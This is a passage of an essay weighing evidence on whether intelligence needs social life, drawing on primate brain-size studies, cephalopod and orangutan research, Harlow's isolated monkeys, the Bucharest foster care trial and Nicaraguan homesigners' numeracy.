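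DeCasien agrees that extra energy can't explain why a larger brain would be an advantage. She argues that fruit provides the energy and is hard enough to find that a larger brain is useful. Dunbar and Shultz object that most primates show no foraging innovations while a few show many, which poorly matches the gradual variation in brain size across the order. This is a fair objection to tool use as a general explanation, but a weaker one to remembering where the fruit trees are, which every fruit-eater has to do.

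The anatomy of memory is a bigger problem for DeCasien's diet hypothesis. If eating fruit selected for spatial memory, the hippocampus and other regions involved in it should be larger in fruit-eaters. But relative to the rest of the brain, these regions are larger in primates with poorer diets and in solitary primates. Primates with better diets have larger visual areas if they are active by day and larger areas for smell if they are active at night. The same is true of group-living species, perhaps because good eyesight helps an animal both to spot ripe fruit and to read its companions' behaviour. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* finds that daily travel distance and population density both played a role in the evolution of two areas involved in planning and decisions, in proportions that differ between the two.

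Dunbar's other complaint was that DeCasien and colleagues should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with absolute brain size and neocortex size, whereas diet correlates with brain size relative to body size. That would explain some of the disagreement. But with a larger sample of species, diet quality predicts relative neocortex size at least as well as social complexity does. Powell and colleagues also recovered the group-size effect with whole brains just by changing which species they included, so the choice of species seems to matter more than the choice of measure.

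In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (July 2026), Dunbar restates his position with new calculations. He compares pairs of primate species to see whether the one with the larger brain for its body also eats more fruit or lives in a larger group. The correlation was 0.415 for fruit and 0.612 for group size. He then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another by way of a third. The only significant path ran from group size through brain size to body size. On his account, species that move into dangerous open country form larger groups for protection. They need larger brains to hold those groups together, and a richer diet lets them sustain those brains. He adds that the two studies that found no link between brain size and group size had tested constraints without realizing it.

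This doesn't settle the matter. The mediation analysis included brain size, body size and group size but not diet, so it could not have identified diet as the cause. The gap between the two correlations could easily be chance in a sample of about two dozen pairs. Dunbar was also rechecking an earlier analysis of Stephan's measurements, so the species again come from the sample in which group size predicts brain size best. Powell and colleagues object more generally that analyses of this type fit correlations to a causal story the researcher has already chosen and can't discover the causes.

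Other tests have been no more decisive. Powell and colleagues reason that if diet merely supplied energy, brain size should track diet more closely than it tracks home range, and it doesn't. This suggests that finding the way around a large area takes intelligence. But an animal with a large brain needs more food and may have to travel further to get it. *Whatever you want*, which examines why results in this field conflict, mentions a similar possibility for diet, that large brains came first and required richer food. Grabowski and colleagues found that brains shrank in leaf-eaters rather than growing in fruit-eaters. This could mean that a leaf-eater's large gut uses up energy the brain would need, as the constraint view implies, or that leaf-eaters lost an ability they no longer used. Comparisons among living primates probably can't separate the two accounts, because both predict much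 the same correlations.

Neither account makes social life necessary for large brains to evolve. In the 2026 paper, Dunbar writes that "ecology certainly lies at the root of the need for large social groups", so even in his view, predators started the process and primates responded by living socially. DeCasien expects that social demands and diet shaped brains together. If finding fruit contributed independently, social pressure is not the only thing that can lead to larger brains. But the primate data can't isolate the effect of finding fruit, because nearly all the fruit-eaters in these samples also have social lives.

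### Simulating the human case

In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a mathematical model of how social and ecological challenges affect the evolution of human brain size. Its simulated individuals divide their energy between brain, body and reproduction. A larger brain uses more energy but lets them learn skills for obtaining more. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mixture of challenges these individuals faced. The mixture that most closely matched human brain and body sizes was 60 per cent ecological challenges, such as getting food alone, 30 per cent cooperative ones, such as getting food with partners, and 10 per cent competition between groups.

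A later version of the model makes those shares harder to interpret. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. In this version, selection favours having more ovarian follicles (the structures that hold developing eggs) at a late stage of maturity, and never favours large brains as such. The simulated bodies develop in such a way that genes that increase the number of these follicles also enlarge the brain. This link appears if individuals live in a challenging environment and, it seems, have a culture that accumulates knowledge.

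If this is right, large human brains began as a by-product, and the long argument over what they evolved *for* rests on a mistake. Other people would still matter in the model, but more as a source of knowledge than as rivals to outwit. However, reproducing the fossil record shows only that the model's conditions could have been enough, and quite different conditions might reproduce it too. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) therefore propose expressing each hypothesis as a model and choosing the one that best predicts how brains and bodies grew and evolved. This would require supporters of the rival hypotheses to build models detailed enough to compare.

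### Magpies in large and small groups

Comparisons within one species avoid many of these problems, because the animals share most of their ancestry and anatomy, and researchers can test how well they learn instead of measuring their brains. Ashton and colleagues tested wild magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds in Western Australia. The four tasks measured self-control, learning which colour marked the food, relearning after the colours were swapped, and memory for places. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, which gave a general factor resembling the human *g*. Birds from larger groups scored higher on this factor, and differences in food intake, body size and fear of new objects did not explain the result. In young birds tested 100, 200 and 300 days after leaving the nest, the link with group size appeared only as they got older, which suggests that group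 size affects how the birds develop.

The direction of causation is still uncertain. Females that scored higher also reproduced more successfully, and young magpies rarely leave home, so clever families could produce large groups even if living in a large group doesn't make magpies clever. Ashton and colleagues raise the possibility that group size and intelligence influence each other.

Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, looked for the kinds of contact that might be responsible. They watched the birds for 765 hours and gave the fledglings a board with two wells, one covered by a lighter lid and the other by a darker lid of the same colour. Food was under only one shade, and a bird passed once it had chosen correctly in 10 of 12 consecutive trials. At 300 days, fledglings needed fewer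 trials if they came from larger groups, if more group members had attacked or threatened them, or if they joined in the calls of more group members. The researchers used 16 measures of social contact, so one or two of these links could be due to chance.

Every fledgling that started the task passed it within four days, and about three-quarters passed on the first day. Birds in small groups learned more slowly, so a larger group may well help magpies with this kind of learning, but it isn't necessary. None of the birds grew up alone, so the studies can't show what a magpie would learn without company.

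Speechley, Ashton and co-workers also ran a meta-analysis of many studies and found a positive link between sociality and cognition, so the magpie result is unlikely to be a fluke. But pooling studies can't remove a flaw that many of them share. Ashton and colleagues list 22 studies of how social surroundings relate to cognition within a species, and 19 report a positive effect. Many of the 19 measured parts of the brain rather than what the animals could do. Several compared animals raised in company with animals raised in isolation, and stress may have impaired the isolated animals.

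### From brain size to intelligence

Explaining brain size would not explain how it relates to general intelligence. Larger-brained species do better on some tests of self-control and problem-solving, but the relationship is loose and depends on how one measures the brain. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans. Dividing brain size by the size expected for an animal's body puts humans first, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that it also ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order. Total size can also miss changes in different parts of the brain that offset each other. When primates became active by day, their visual areas grew and their areas for smell shrank, so the brain as a whole changed less than its abilities did.

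Tests of behaviour avoid this problem, and they don't show that a more demanding social life makes an animal more intelligent in general. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 rhesus macaques, which have a steep and aggressive pecking order, with 40 Barbary macaques, which are more easygoing. The two species did about equally well at following a person's gaze and at predicting what the person would do based on what they had seen or wanted. However, individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well across all the tasks combined.

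Research on lemurs, the animals that prompted Jolly's ideas in 1966, bears more directly on general intelligence. Ring-tailed lemurs live in larger groups than many other lemurs, and Schwob and colleagues cite studies in which these lemurs were more sensitive to where others were looking. But they did no better than their close relatives on tests of self-control or spatial reasoning.

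## Octopuses and orangutans: what solitary animals can learn

Nearly all the primates in the brain-size studies live in groups, so those studies can't show how intelligent an animal can become without company. Octopuses and orangutans are better test cases. An octopus gets little or no parental care and avoids other octopuses except to mate. A young orangutan stays with its mother for about eight years and then spends most of its life alone.

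An animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems is different from its stock of knowledge. A clever animal with nobody to learn from may know much less than a less clever one that grew up beside a knowledgeable mother. Company could be essential for either the ability or the knowledge and make little difference to the other.

### A model with three outcomes

Muthukrishna and colleagues built their model of brain evolution on three assumptions. The first is that bigger brains need more calories, take longer to develop and make birth harder. The second is that bigger brains can hold more useful knowledge. The third is that useful knowledge, such as where to find water or how to avoid a predator, helps an animal survive or have more offspring. These assumptions don't require the animal to get its knowledge from others.

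The researchers simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, over 200,000 generations. Individuals inherit a brain size and a tendency to learn from others, with occasional mutations. An individual that learns alone gains an amount of knowledge that depends on its brain size, while one that learns from another gains an amount that depends on what the other knows, minus what is lost in copying. An individual with a brain of size *b* and no knowledge dies before reproducing with probability *b*²/10,000, which is 25% for a brain of size 50 and 100% for one of size 100. Knowledge lowers this risk, most of all in rich environments, where a little knowledge yields a lot of food.

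These simulations ended in one of three ways. Under most settings, individuals in the population learned mainly by themselves, and some of these populations evolved large brains. Under a smaller range of settings, individuals learned mainly from others.

In a very narrow part of that range, knowledge accumulated until an individual of average brain size had less than a one in a thousand chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. That favoured bigger brains and better social learning, which let still more knowledge accumulate. The researchers think this resembles what happened to humans. Populations that started out learning individually reached this point only if copying was almost perfect, a few individuals didn't have most of the offspring, and their ancestors were already good at finding things out. When the researchers started with social learners who knew nothing, individual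 learners quickly took over because there was nothing worth copying.

The model also predicts different patterns for the two kinds of learner:

| Correlation across simulated species | Mostly individual learners | Mostly social learners |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Brain size and amount of social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Brain size and length of the extended youth | −0.53 | 0.17 |

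We can't infer from the model how common each outcome is in nature, because how often each appears in the model depends on which settings the researchers tried. For example, they only considered cases in which copying preserved at least 75 per cent of the knowledge. The model does show that large brains can evolve without much social learning if the three assumptions hold. But even its individual learners live in groups and compete with their neighbours to reproduce, so applying this outcome to solitary animals goes beyond the model.

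### Brain size in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) took that step in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. They call the model's first outcome the asocial brain hypothesis and tested it on cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so the two groups evolved large brains separately. Many cephalopods live short, solitary lives and die after breeding once. Biologists have also recorded cannibalism in at least 21 of the 79 species in the study, which probably makes it harder for these animals to learn from each other.

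The researchers read nearly 4,000 papers to collect data on every species with usable measurements of adult brains. Before running the analysis, they registered their predictions. They expected larger brains in more complex habitats with more food, and a weak, absent or negative link between brain size and social life.

Seafloor species had larger brains than open-water species of the same body length, after allowing for shared ancestry. The estimated difference was 0.58 standard deviations in the logarithm of brain volume, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the species are spread. If the values follow a bell curve, that is enough to move a species from the middle of the range to about the 72nd percentile. Given the model and the data, there is a 95 per cent probability that the difference lies between 0.08, which is almost nothing, and 1.07.

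The estimate for sociality, coded as 1 for species that usually live in schools and 0 for the rest, was −0.26, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.17. Schooling species may therefore have smaller brains, equal ones or slightly larger ones. The result does not show that social cephalopods have larger brains, but it also does not show that social life makes no difference to brain size.

Basava and colleagues describe the effect of habitat as two-thirds as strong as that of body size. This comparison overstates the relative strength of habitat, because the habitat estimate of 0.58 covers the entire difference between open water and the seafloor, while the body size estimate of about 0.75 is for a single standard deviation of body length.

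Octopuses are mostly solitary, so a difference between octopuses and squid could have produced the result for sociality. The researchers checked this by analysing the 54 species of squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives separately, and got almost the same estimate (−0.24), though with a wider interval. They couldn't do the same for octopuses because none live in schools. The only hint in favour of sociality was that the 11 species that tolerate others nearby without schooling had somewhat larger brains (0.37, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.79). But this small category mixes species that form pairs in the wild with species that only tolerate each other in a tank.

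The researchers caution that a complex habitat may select for larger brains, but larger brains might instead let a species move into a complex habitat, or both might be linked to a third trait. Their 79 species are about a tenth of all living cephalopods, and most have only one measured specimen. Data on the length of youth and the complexity of behaviour were too sparse to test the hypothesis's other predictions properly. The prediction about sociality was also easy to satisfy, since only a clearly positive link would have contradicted it.

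Schooling is also a poor proxy for life in a monkey troop, because the social brain hypothesis concerns relationships that an animal has to keep track of, and little is known about whether schooling squid have any. But the case against necessity doesn't depend on the regression. Octopuses have large brains for invertebrates and no stable groups, so managing a group can't be the only thing that leads to large brains. Solitary reptile species also have larger brains for their size than social ones, according to a study that Basava and colleagues cite.

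Octopuses did evolve under pressure from other animals, however. According to the leading account of their intelligence, their ancestors' protective shell shrank, and the soft-bodied animals then had to compete with fish for food and avoid being eaten by them. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) calls this the Packard scenario, after the biologist Andrew Packard. On the broad definition of "social" that includes arms races between predators and prey, the octopus is another product of social evolution. It is a counterexample only to the narrower claim that animals need to live with and learn from their own kind to become intelligent.

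### How general octopus problem-solving is

Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, so the octopus matters as a counterexample only if it can solve a variety of problems. Octopuses navigate, use tools, disguise themselves and sometimes play. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes their cognition as domain-general, meaning that it works in many situations, not only for the tasks a particular way of life requires, and calls this somewhat surprising in such solitary animals. A list of abilities is weak evidence of generality, though, because each could depend on a separate specialised skill.

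*Pull or Push?* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016) describes one of the more detailed experiments. The researchers kept seven wild-caught common octopuses in separate tanks, out of sight of one another. Each octopus first learned to open an L-shaped container with a piece of shrimp inside. Then the researchers put the container on the far side of a transparent partition, with one leg of the L sticking through a tight hole. Octopuses tend to pull hard on whatever they grab and not let go, but pulling alone didn't work. The animal had to ease off and lever the corner of the container through the hole.

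All seven learned to do this, although one took 24 days at ten trials a day. The researchers then changed the puzzle three times, first replacing the transparent partition with an opaque one, then turning the container upside down, and finally presenting it in four orientations in random order. The octopuses often slowed down at first but adapted quickly. Five of the seven passed on the first day with the container upside down, and six on the first day of random orientations. They did about as well with the two new orientations as with the two they had practised, so they had learned more than a fixed sequence of movements.

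It is less clear what the octopuses had learned. Richter and colleagues conclude that the animals used flexible strategies that went beyond simple trial and error, but think it very likely that they fell back on trial and error once the orientation became unpredictable. An octopus could succeed at any orientation by trying to lever the container in every direction, without understanding its shape.

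The experiment also provides little evidence about breadth, since all the later stages were versions of one puzzle. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, octopuses failed to learn to pull a lever for food. If octopuses had a general factor like the human *g*, the quick learners at one stage should tend to be quick at the next. But the octopus that took 24 days to master the hole had needed only four to master the container, while another took 16 days to master the container and was then much quicker at the hole. These results show no sign of a general factor, though seven animals are far too few to rule one out.

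Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, gave octopuses a puzzle box containing food. Those that approached new objects more readily were more likely to open the box, but they didn't open it any faster. Some octopuses may therefore have failed because they were reluctant to try.

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) warns against treating other species' minds as lesser versions of the human mind, and gives cephalopods as an example. An animal's body determines how it explores the world, and therefore what it can know about the world. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting both failures and successes on cognitive tests. For example, a lever task may be a poor test for an octopus, which has eight soft arms and tends to pull experimental equipment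 apart.

The experiments show a modest degree of generality. Octopuses can learn to solve an unfamiliar problem and adjust when it changes, without teachers or companions, so some flexible problem-solving doesn't require company. But nobody in these experiments gave the same octopuses a broad set of unrelated tasks, as Herrmann's team did with apes, so we can't tell how their general ability compares with a chimpanzee's. Each octopus also has to build its knowledge almost from nothing, and that knowledge is lost when it dies after a short life.

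### What a young orangutan learns to eat

Orangutans have much longer to learn, and for the first several years they are almost never alone. By the time a Sumatran orangutan leaves its mother, it knows nearly as many foods as an adult. In *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025) asked whether a young orangutan could have discovered those foods by itself. Taking young orangutans from their mothers would be cruel and probably kill them, so the researchers built a simulation from 12 years of observations at Suaq Balimbing in Indonesia, covering 132 animals and more than 22,000 hours.

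Each simulated orangutan starts out knowing none of the 262 available foods and visits about 27 feeding sites a day until it is 15. If it doesn't know the food at a site, it may explore it by handling or biting it. After one to four explorations, depending on how hard the food is to process, it adds the food to its diet. The probability that it explores depends on its age and on whether it is near another orangutan. The researchers took these probabilities from the wild orangutans, who explored more when they were within ten metres of another orangutan. They also explored more after "peering", or closely watching another orangutan feed. Young orangutans explored a food in the hour after peering about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in the hour before.

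The researchers estimated that a wild adult eats about 248 foods and counted 90 per cent of that, or 223, as an adult-like diet. They then ran 250 simulated lives under each of three conditions:

| Ways of learning available | Foods known at 9 | Foods known at 15 | Adult-like diet by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being led to food, staying near others, peering | 224 | 226 | 196 of 250 |
| Being led to food, staying near others | 213 | 214 | 4 of 250 |
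| Being led to food | 152 | 154 | 0 of 250 |

The simulated orangutans reached an adult-like diet at an average age of 7.5 when they could learn in all three ways. Wild orangutans become independent at about 8, and the closeness of the two ages is a good reason to take the simulation seriously.

Simulated orangutans that couldn't peer learned about 95 per cent as many foods as those with every advantage. The Max Planck Society's *Orangutans can’t master their complex diets without cultural knowledge* (2025) reports a lower figure, 85 per cent, because that is a percentage of the full wild diet of roughly 250 foods, which even the orangutans with every advantage didn't completely learn. Staying near others mattered much more, and without it the total fell to about two-thirds.

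Even this last group was not really learning alone, because its members still visited as many feeding sites a day as young orangutans that follow their mothers. Howard-Spink and colleagues could not remove this advantage, because no wild infant lives without its mother and they had no data on how much food an infant would find by itself. They expect that an orangutan without a guide would learn far fewer foods, if it survived at all.

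In other respects, the simulation may exaggerate the need for company. In the simulation, other orangutans affect a young one's learning at a feeding site only by making it more likely to explore, and it never picks up a technique by watching them. A simulated orangutan that explored just as much for some other reason would therefore learn just as many foods. Hunger could be such a reason, but the researchers left it out because they couldn't estimate its effect. They note that orangutans released into the wild after captivity sometimes explore more, though at the risk of eating something poisonous. The simulation also assumes that closeness causes exploration, but young orangutans may sometimes move closer to their mothers because they are already interested in the food.

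These results concern how much an orangutan knows, and they don't imply that one raised with less company would be worse at solving a new problem. In the simulation, an orangutan can master any food by itself in a few attempts, but with its usual level of curiosity, it can't get through enough foods alone before it has to feed itself. It needs company while growing up to learn a full diet. That diet is partly passed down, because the mother chooses where to feed using what she learned when she was young.

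### Whether social learning improves individual learning

Van Schaik's version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis connects the two. It makes one prediction about how individuals develop and another about how species evolve. The first is that a young animal with more chances to learn from others will acquire more skills. It can apply that experience to new problems, so it gets better at solving them by itself.

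The prediction that selection for learning from others also improves individual learning assumes that the two use many of the same mental processes. If they do, then after many generations, members of a sociable species should be better at solving problems than members of a less sociable one, even when both grow up in the same conditions. In *The Ecology of Social Learning in Animals and its Link with Intelligence*, van Schaik, Graber and colleagues found that young birds and mammals almost universally rely on information from others to acquire skills, and concluded that intelligent species will generally be cultural.

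The assumption about shared mental processes matters most. If social and individual learning relied on separate processes, selection for copying could produce an animal that copies very well but has no talent for learning on its own. Muthukrishna's simulation can't show whether the processes are shared, because it assumes that a bigger brain always improves individual learning, even if the brain evolved for learning from others.

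Forss and colleagues tested the evolutionary prediction on the two orangutan species, whose ancestors separated about a million years ago. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans live closer together and tolerate company better than Bornean ones, so their young have more chances to learn from others. Sumatran orangutans also seem to use such chances more. *Orangutan males make increased use of social learning opportunities* (2024) reports that Sumatran males who move to a new area peer at the residents more often than Bornean males do.

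Differences in knowledge would distort a test of ability in wild orangutans, so the researchers tested 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans in nine European zoos, where both species live in similar conditions. All were born in zoos and raised by their mothers, and each worked alone, with no people nearby. In one task, the orangutan could see fruit through a hole too small to reach through, and had to look away from the fruit to find a larger opening. In another, it had to use a stick to get honey out of a straight channel and a flexible rope to get it out of a bent one. The other tasks were pushing food along a tube without dropping it into a trap, and learning which colour of lid hid food, then relearning after the colours changed.

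The odds of solving a task were more than six times as high for Sumatran orangutans as for Bornean ones. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a Bornean orangutan had a 50 per cent chance on some task, a Sumatran one would have about 87 per cent. The estimate is very imprecise, and given its standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 30. But the Bornean orangutans did not do better on any task, and the only three animals that used the rope correctly on the bent channel were Sumatran.

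Sumatran orangutans may solve more problems than Bornean ones because of temperament as much as intelligence. Bornean orangutans handled the equipment more roughly and opened more wrong lids even after they knew which colour hid the food. Sumatran orangutans took longer to try an unfamiliar food. Forss and colleagues suggest that self-control and caution explain the Sumatran species' greater success. That is reasonable, but patience could also evolve for reasons unrelated to learning from others.

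Brain size is another complication. The researchers chose these species partly because their brains are similar in size, but *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (Whitehead, Laland and colleagues, 2019) cites reports that Sumatran orangutans' brains are 2 to 10 per cent larger than Bornean ones. For one Bornean subspecies the gap is about 14 per cent, and zoo records don't show whether any of the animals tested belonged to it. The hypothesis predicts larger brains, but they would also fit several rival hypotheses.

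The biggest weakness is that only two species were compared. Thirty-three animals can show that the two populations differ, but they provide only one comparison for explaining why. Any other difference between Sumatra and Borneo over the past million years could be responsible. Food is an obvious candidate, because a better supply could let orangutans live closer together and also support a larger brain. Migrant males also peer more when food is plentiful, so the amount of social learning may depend partly on food supply.

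Comparisons of many species avoid this problem but rely on cruder evidence. Across primates, species with more recorded instances of social learning tend to have larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues give the correlation as 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry. These figures come from counts of published reports, which only roughly measure how much an animal learns from others, and Whitehead and colleagues say that the field needs standardised measures. The correlation could also arise if large brains evolved for some other reason and made social learning easier.

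*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises a different objection, based on a study of young baboons. Females that foraged well at about a year old, around weaning, survived and reproduced better over their lifetimes. If the skills that matter most are in place that early, later learning from the wider group may contribute less than the hypothesis suggests. The objection applies less to learning from the mother, who is a young orangutan's main source of knowledge and stays with a baboon throughout its first year.

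Octopuses solve new problems with hardly any culture, which is awkward for the idea that intelligence and culture go together. The hypothesis can allow for them, because it says that social learning makes intelligence more worthwhile and leaves open that other things can too. It may still explain why apes are more intelligent than they would have been with more solitary ancestors. But the Bornean orangutans, whose ancestors had fewer companions to learn from, also solved many of the tasks, and the comparison gives no reason to think that even less company would have left them unable to solve any.

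## People and monkeys raised with little social contact

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Harry Harlow and his co-workers began raising rhesus monkeys alone. Their experiments are among the few direct tests of whether an individual needs contact with others to become intelligent. The nearest human evidence comes from a trial of foster care in Romania and from deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a language. All of these monkeys and people inherited their brains from social ancestors, so the studies are evidence about whether an individual needs social contact while growing up, not about whether intelligence needed it to evolve.

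### Monkeys in isolation

*Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* describes the two main methods of isolating infant monkeys that Harlow's laboratory used. In total isolation, an infant lived in a cage where it could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. In partial isolation, it could see, hear and smell other monkeys but not touch them.

Isolation severely damaged the monkeys' social behaviour. Strongin, Gluck and Frank report that the monkeys slapped and bit themselves and made bizarre limb movements. In *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, Arling and Harlow (1967) studied females that had grown up without a mother or early contact with other young monkeys. When these females had infants, they were distinctly deficient in the basic patterns of maternal care.

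Isolation harmed the monkeys' learning much less than their social behaviour. According to Strongin and colleagues, isolated monkeys could do about as well as normally raised ones on all learning tasks except complex ones. The researchers took this as a reason to hope that therapy could repair the animals' social behaviour.

Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz (1973), in *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning*, compared monkeys from enriched surroundings with partially isolated ones. The enriched monkeys were no better at learning which of two objects hid food, or at remembering for a short time where they had seen food put. They did better on complex oddity problems, in which the reward is under whichever object doesn't match the others.

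Oddity problems test something closer to general intelligence than ordinary discrimination does, because a monkey that has learned the rule can apply it to objects it has never seen. Harlow had already studied a similar ability, which he called a learning set, by giving monkeys a long series of two-choice problems, each with a new pair of objects. The monkeys needed many trials to solve the early problems. On later ones, according to *Structure learning in action*, they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95 per cent of the time. Their first choice in each problem was a guess, but they had learned to stay with an object if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. An isolated monkey could do well at ordinary discrimination without this more general skill, by remembering one object at a time.

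The oddity result is the worrying one, but it doesn't show that company made the difference. Enriched surroundings usually offer more to look at and handle as well as more companions. Scores also depended on where the test took place. Enriched monkeys tested in their home surroundings did better than those the researchers had moved to an adjoining room. If changing rooms can lower a monkey's score, the agitation of a monkey that bites itself can lower its score too.

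Ethics committees would most likely forbid total isolation of monkeys today, so recent experiments use milder treatment and other species. *Development of visual-stimulus reversal learning-memory in mice is dependent on social interaction* (2026) compares mice that lived alone from about five weeks of age with mice that stayed with one or two littermates. The isolated mice needed a similar amount of initial training. Like the isolated monkeys, though, they did worse on the harder task, reversal learning, in which an animal has to relearn which image is rewarded after the rewarded and unrewarded images are swapped.

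### Foster care in Bucharest

Children in orphanages tend to have low IQs, and reviews such as *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* find that the later a family adopts them, the lower their IQ usually is. But families may prefer babies who seem alert and healthy, in which case the children left behind would have scored lower anyway. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care at random.

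The project enrolled 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from all six of the city's institutions for young children. The researchers chose half to go to foster families by drawing slips of paper from a hat. The other half received "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the team set up and paid for its own network. The team did not stop children in the second group from leaving if the authorities found them a home.

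*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports how 95 of these children did at 18, alongside 40 Romanians of the same age who had never lived in an institution.

| Average score at 18 | Foster care | Care as usual | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full IQ** | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 76.4 | 65.9 | 95.0 |
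| Processing speed | 79.2 | 71.9 | 95.7 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 76.8 | 71.3 | 96.0 |
| Working memory | 81.8 | 74.4 | 97.0 |

The researchers estimated that foster care raised IQ by 9 points. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 17, but earlier assessments of the same children had found gaps of 5.3 to 8.6 points, so the benefit seems to have lasted. The estimate may understate the effect of family life, because the analysis kept the children in their original randomly assigned groups, and by 18 most of the care-as-usual group had moved to families too.

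The effect of age at placement was less clear. Among the fostered children, each month of delay was associated with a score about 0.8 points lower at 18, or roughly 10 points for a year. That estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. When the project pooled its results across all ages and outcomes, children placed earlier did better in early childhood, but the advantage had faded by adolescence. Children who stayed with their original foster family did better than those who moved, though lower-scoring children may have been harder to keep in one home.

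The never-institutionalised teenagers were not part of the random assignment, so the large gap between them and both other groups may reflect differences that existed before birth, for instance in their mothers' health and nutrition.

### What else neglect takes away

The children in the Bucharest institutions lacked attentive adults but lived among other children, so the results don't show the effect of growing up without social contact. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes typical institutions as having many children per caregiver, rigid schedules and long periods when staff left children alone. A child in such a place hears less conversation, has less to explore and may also eat badly. The review *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* uses the same Bucharest children as evidence about recovery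 from poor nutrition.

Humphreys and colleagues tried to find out which part of foster care helped. They had filmed the children with their caregivers at ages two and a half and three and a half, and scored how sensitive and stimulating the caregivers were. These scores accounted statistically for 49 per cent of the effect on IQ, and the security of the child's attachment to the caregiver accounted for 71 per cent. The two shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 per cent. Height, weight and head circumference did not account for a significant share, which is some evidence against nutrition as the main explanation.

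This analysis is weaker than the trial, because nobody assigned caregivers' warmth at random. A lively child may draw more attention from an adult, and the liveliness rather than the attention could explain the later IQ. The researchers say they can't rule out effects of nutrition, schooling or neighbourhood.

Even so, the project provides the best evidence that other people's care raises general intelligence, not only social skill. The scores differed most on verbal comprehension, but the children who had spent time in institutions were about 20 points or more behind on every part of the test, including the puzzles with shapes. Five of them were too impaired to take the test, but the rest could follow its instructions and solve some of its problems. The trial therefore shows that neglect lowers intelligence a great deal, but it doesn't show that intelligence can't develop without care.

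More extreme cases are less informative than they seem. In 1970, the authorities in California found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her tied up in a room for most of her life and beaten her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. People also cite "feral" children such as Victor, who came out of the woods in southern France around 1800 and hardly learned to speak. But nobody knows what either child would have been like with a normal upbringing. Some such children may have been born with a disability, which may be why their parents abandoned or hid them. Genie had also suffered violence and malnutrition, so we can't tell from her case alone which effects came from isolation.

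### Counting without number words

Some deaf adults in Nicaragua provide a cleaner comparison, because they had company all their lives and lacked only a shared language. They can't hear Spanish, and nobody taught them a sign language. Each communicates through homesign, a system of gestures they invented at home. Homesign has some grammar, but relatives and friends understand it only partly and never use it among themselves.

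*Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) tested four homesigners in their twenties. All had jobs and friends, and they did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at mentally rotating objects. All four also recognised notes and coins and could judge their relative value.

The homesigners had more trouble with exact numbers. In matching tasks, the experimenter laid out some discs or knocked on the participant's fist a number of times, and the participant had to produce the same number. The homesigners were right 93 per cent of the time for one, two or three items, but only 33 per cent for larger numbers. Their answers were usually close. One man held up nine fingers to describe a cartoon of ten sheep.

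Lack of schooling doesn't explain the result, because hearing Nicaraguans who had never gone to school scored 91 per cent on the larger numbers. The experimenter's improvised gestures don't explain it either, because two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent when she explained the tasks to them in the same way. The homesigners understood that a collection has one exact number. When the experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers and then stirred the objects, the homesigners repeated the same number 97 per cent of the time. When she added or removed objects, they always changed the number, but they had no reliable way to work out the new one.

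They didn't invent one, either. When the discs were in plain view, they kept track on their fingers and were often off by one or two. They could have guaranteed a match without counting by placing one of their own discs next to each one they saw.

*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were first exposed to language late had difficulty representing even three or fewer items. People may therefore not reliably develop this ability without language. However, the adult homesigners did not have this difficulty, so the children's development may only have been delayed.

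Spaepen and colleagues compare the homesigners with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. Like the homesigners, the Pirahã match small numbers accurately and larger ones roughly. They have a full language and plenty of company, so language and company are not enough for exact counting. People seem to need a counting system inherited from others, but they may not have to learn it through conversation. The researchers suggest that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might also lead people to exact numbers.

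### A language that children made together

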